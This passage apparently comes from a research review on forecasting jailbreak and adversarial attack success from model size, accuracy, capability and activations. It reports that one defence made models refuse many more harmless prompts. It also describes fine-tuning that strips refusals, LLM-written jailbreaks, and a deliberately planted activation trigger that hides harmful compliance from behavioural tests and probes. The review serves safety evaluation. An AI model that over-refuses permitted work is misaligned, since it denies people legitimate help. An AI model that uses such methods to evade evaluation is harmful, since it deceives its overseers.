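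The defence also made models refuse more harmless requests. Among the models used to choose the examples, the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 73% to 41% as measured by phrase matching, and from 68% to 47% as judged by GPT-4o-mini. On new attacks, ASR fell by about as much as the share of harmless prompts answered. The defence transferred, but it did little to help models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

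### Model size and the amount of training data

Size requires no testing at all. For image models, Zimmerli's estimates of 3.2 points per tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 per tenfold increase in parameters each ignore the other factor. But larger models also tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59). An equation that includes both separates their effects:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

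The effect of data almost disappears, but the effect of size barely changes. The attacks were colour shifts, overlaid patterns, altered backgrounds, image corruptions and artistic renderings, so the equation may not hold for gradient attacks such as PGD.

The equation predicts poorly for models of equal size. Zimmerli tested two versions of BEiTv2, an 86-million-parameter vision transformer. One was fine-tuned on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, and the other was fine-tuned on a larger version of ImageNet first. The equation predicts an attack success rate (ASR) of about 35% for both, but their actual ASRs were 25.4% and 20.1%. Four CLIP models with 428 million parameters each had ASRs ranging from 18.5% to 27.1%. Two of these were trained on about 2 billion images each, but their ASRs differed by 5.5 percentage points.

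The relationship with size also doesn't hold for every task. Howe and colleagues fine-tuned text classifiers from the Pythia family, whose models share a design and pre-training data. On film reviews, a gradient-guided attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model (7.6 million parameters) and less than 20% of the time against the largest (nearly 12 billion). But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Safety-trained Qwen2.5 chat models did become steadily more robust with size.

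Fine-tuned versions of one base model are all the same size, so a formula based on size alone predicts the same attack success for each of them, however well it fits unrelated models. This is also true of versions made with LoRA, because merging the update into the original weights adds no parameters. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) studies safety in sets of models that share a base, including public models derived from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, some adapted for coding and others altered to stop refusing.

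Fine-tuning can also change ASR as much as a large difference in model size does. Zimmerli fine-tuned ResNet-50 on images partly covered by geometric patterns. On one new pattern, ASR was 38.7% for the original model and below 16% for all three fine-tuned versions. If ASR falls 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, a model would need about 50 times as many parameters to match that improvement.

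The amount of fine-tuning data varies between versions, but its content can matter more. Pandey and colleagues' harmful datasets weakened Llama far more than the Alpaca dataset did, though each was about a tenth of Alpaca's size.

### Accuracy and general capability

Unlike size, accuracy can differ between fine-tuned versions of the same model. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues, 2022) compared 11 ways of preparing training data for BERT. Some altered the texts but kept their labels, while others changed the label or blended texts from different classes. The researchers used TextFooler and two other methods to attack the versions trained on ten original examples per class.

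On sentiment tasks, accuracy and robustness had a correlation of −0.28, so more accurate versions tended to be slightly less robust. This relationship is weak and accounts for about 8% of the variation. Eleven versions on three sentiment datasets give at most 33 models, and even with all 33, the correlation would have to be beyond ±0.34 to be significant. On topic classification, however, the best of the methods that change or blend labels usually improved both accuracy and robustness. A developer would therefore need to know the direction of the relationship for each task before using accuracy to predict ASR.

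Accuracy can be a misleading predictor of attack success. On IMDB reviews, one mixture of alterations raised BERT's accuracy from 64.7% to 75.0%, but the success rate of an attack that introduces spelling errors rose from 25% to 79%.

For chat models, general capability predicts ASR better. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write jailbreaks for 29 target models and recorded the highest ASR any attacker achieved on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries per request. A curve based on the target's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, explained 83% of the variation in this ASR. ASR fell quickly once the target scored higher than the strongest attacker. The fit excludes four early Llama models that were much more robust than their scores implied, so a developer who relied on capability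 would have misjudged some models with strong safety training.

Capability is a less useful predictor of attack success for fine-tuned versions of a model. To use 22 models as attackers, Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 1,500 harmful examples, which removed their tendency to refuse but was meant to preserve their general abilities. Two versions of a model can therefore have similar test scores but differ greatly in safety.

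A weak model can also appear robust because it fails to follow the attack. *SoK* (2025) reports that Ministral 8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain harmful requests, but to an average of only 24.8% after attacks had rewritten them.

### The cost of each method

Reading a model's activations takes less compute than generating answers, but learning how to interpret them requires examples. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) provides a well-tested example of this approach, although it predicts emergent misalignment rather than attack success. Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour that spreads beyond the subject of the fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on harmful medical advice may start giving dangerous advice on other subjects.

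Their monitor runs 115 neutral prompts through the model and measures how far its average activation has moved along seven directions, including harmlessness and power-seeking. For each of four base models, they fitted the monitor to 156 checkpoints from 12 fine-tuning runs and measured misalignment at every checkpoint by grading the model's answers. The table compares the monitor with the other methods.

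| Method | Work for each new model | Work beforehand | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a sample | Generate and judge 50 answers | None | Answers |
| Compare answers | Generate, judge and embed 5–10 answers | About 215,000 answers from 82 models | Answers |
| Read activations | Process 115 prompts without generating answers | 156 checkpoints with graded answers, per base model | Weights |

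Running a small sample of attacks estimates ASR directly, and the margin of error is easy to calculate. Sampling takes a lot of compute when each attack needs its own search, as gradient-guided jailbreaks do. Comparing answers makes sense for an organisation that tests many models and keeps the results. Using activations would suit a developer who fine-tunes the same base model repeatedly and wants an ASR estimate every few training steps, since one set of graded checkpoints could be reused across many runs.

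### Activations against behavioural tests

No published study seems to forecast ASR for the same fine-tuned models both from activations and from a small sample of attacks, then compare the errors. The closest studies each leave out part of that comparison.

Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitor on 468 checkpoints from 36 runs, using three fine-tuning datasets that were not used to fit it. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its graded answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. It did better than simpler measurements such as the total drift in activations, the training loss and the size of the weight change. It is unclear from these comparisons whether grading a few dozen answers would have worked as well. They also tested the monitor on the same four base models they had used to fit it,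 and they warn that a different model or training method may require new calibration.

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, compared behavioural tests, a fixed probe and deliberate changes to activations. They trained versions of three small chat models to refuse harmful requests as usual, but to comply when the researchers added a particular small vector to the activations of one middle layer. Ordinary harmful requests did not distinguish these versions from the originals. A probe trained on the original model's activations also missed the difference, because it separated refusals from harmful answers almost perfectly in both versions.

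Changing the models' activations revealed the hidden weakness. Small changes optimised for each prompt produced harmful answers on 54–86% of prompts in the altered models and 3–48% in the originals. Random changes of the same size produced harmful answers on at most 12% of prompts. But the weakness did not predict jailbreak success. Compared with the original models, jailbreaks succeeded more often on the altered Llama model and less often on the altered Gemma model. Jiang and colleagues built the altered models deliberately and do not claim that ordinary fine-tuning produces such models.

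Activations could also help a developer decide which attacks to run. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) examines a Llama model fine-tuned for cybersecurity that misclassifies some disguised malicious scripts. The model's activations still contain evidence of malice, but the fine-tuned layers can suppress it or reverse its effect. The paper proposes measuring how this signal has changed for each family of malicious command and using the result to guide further tests. Nghiem and colleagues likewise recommend using their monitor to decide when to run behavioural tests, which would still provide the final measurement.
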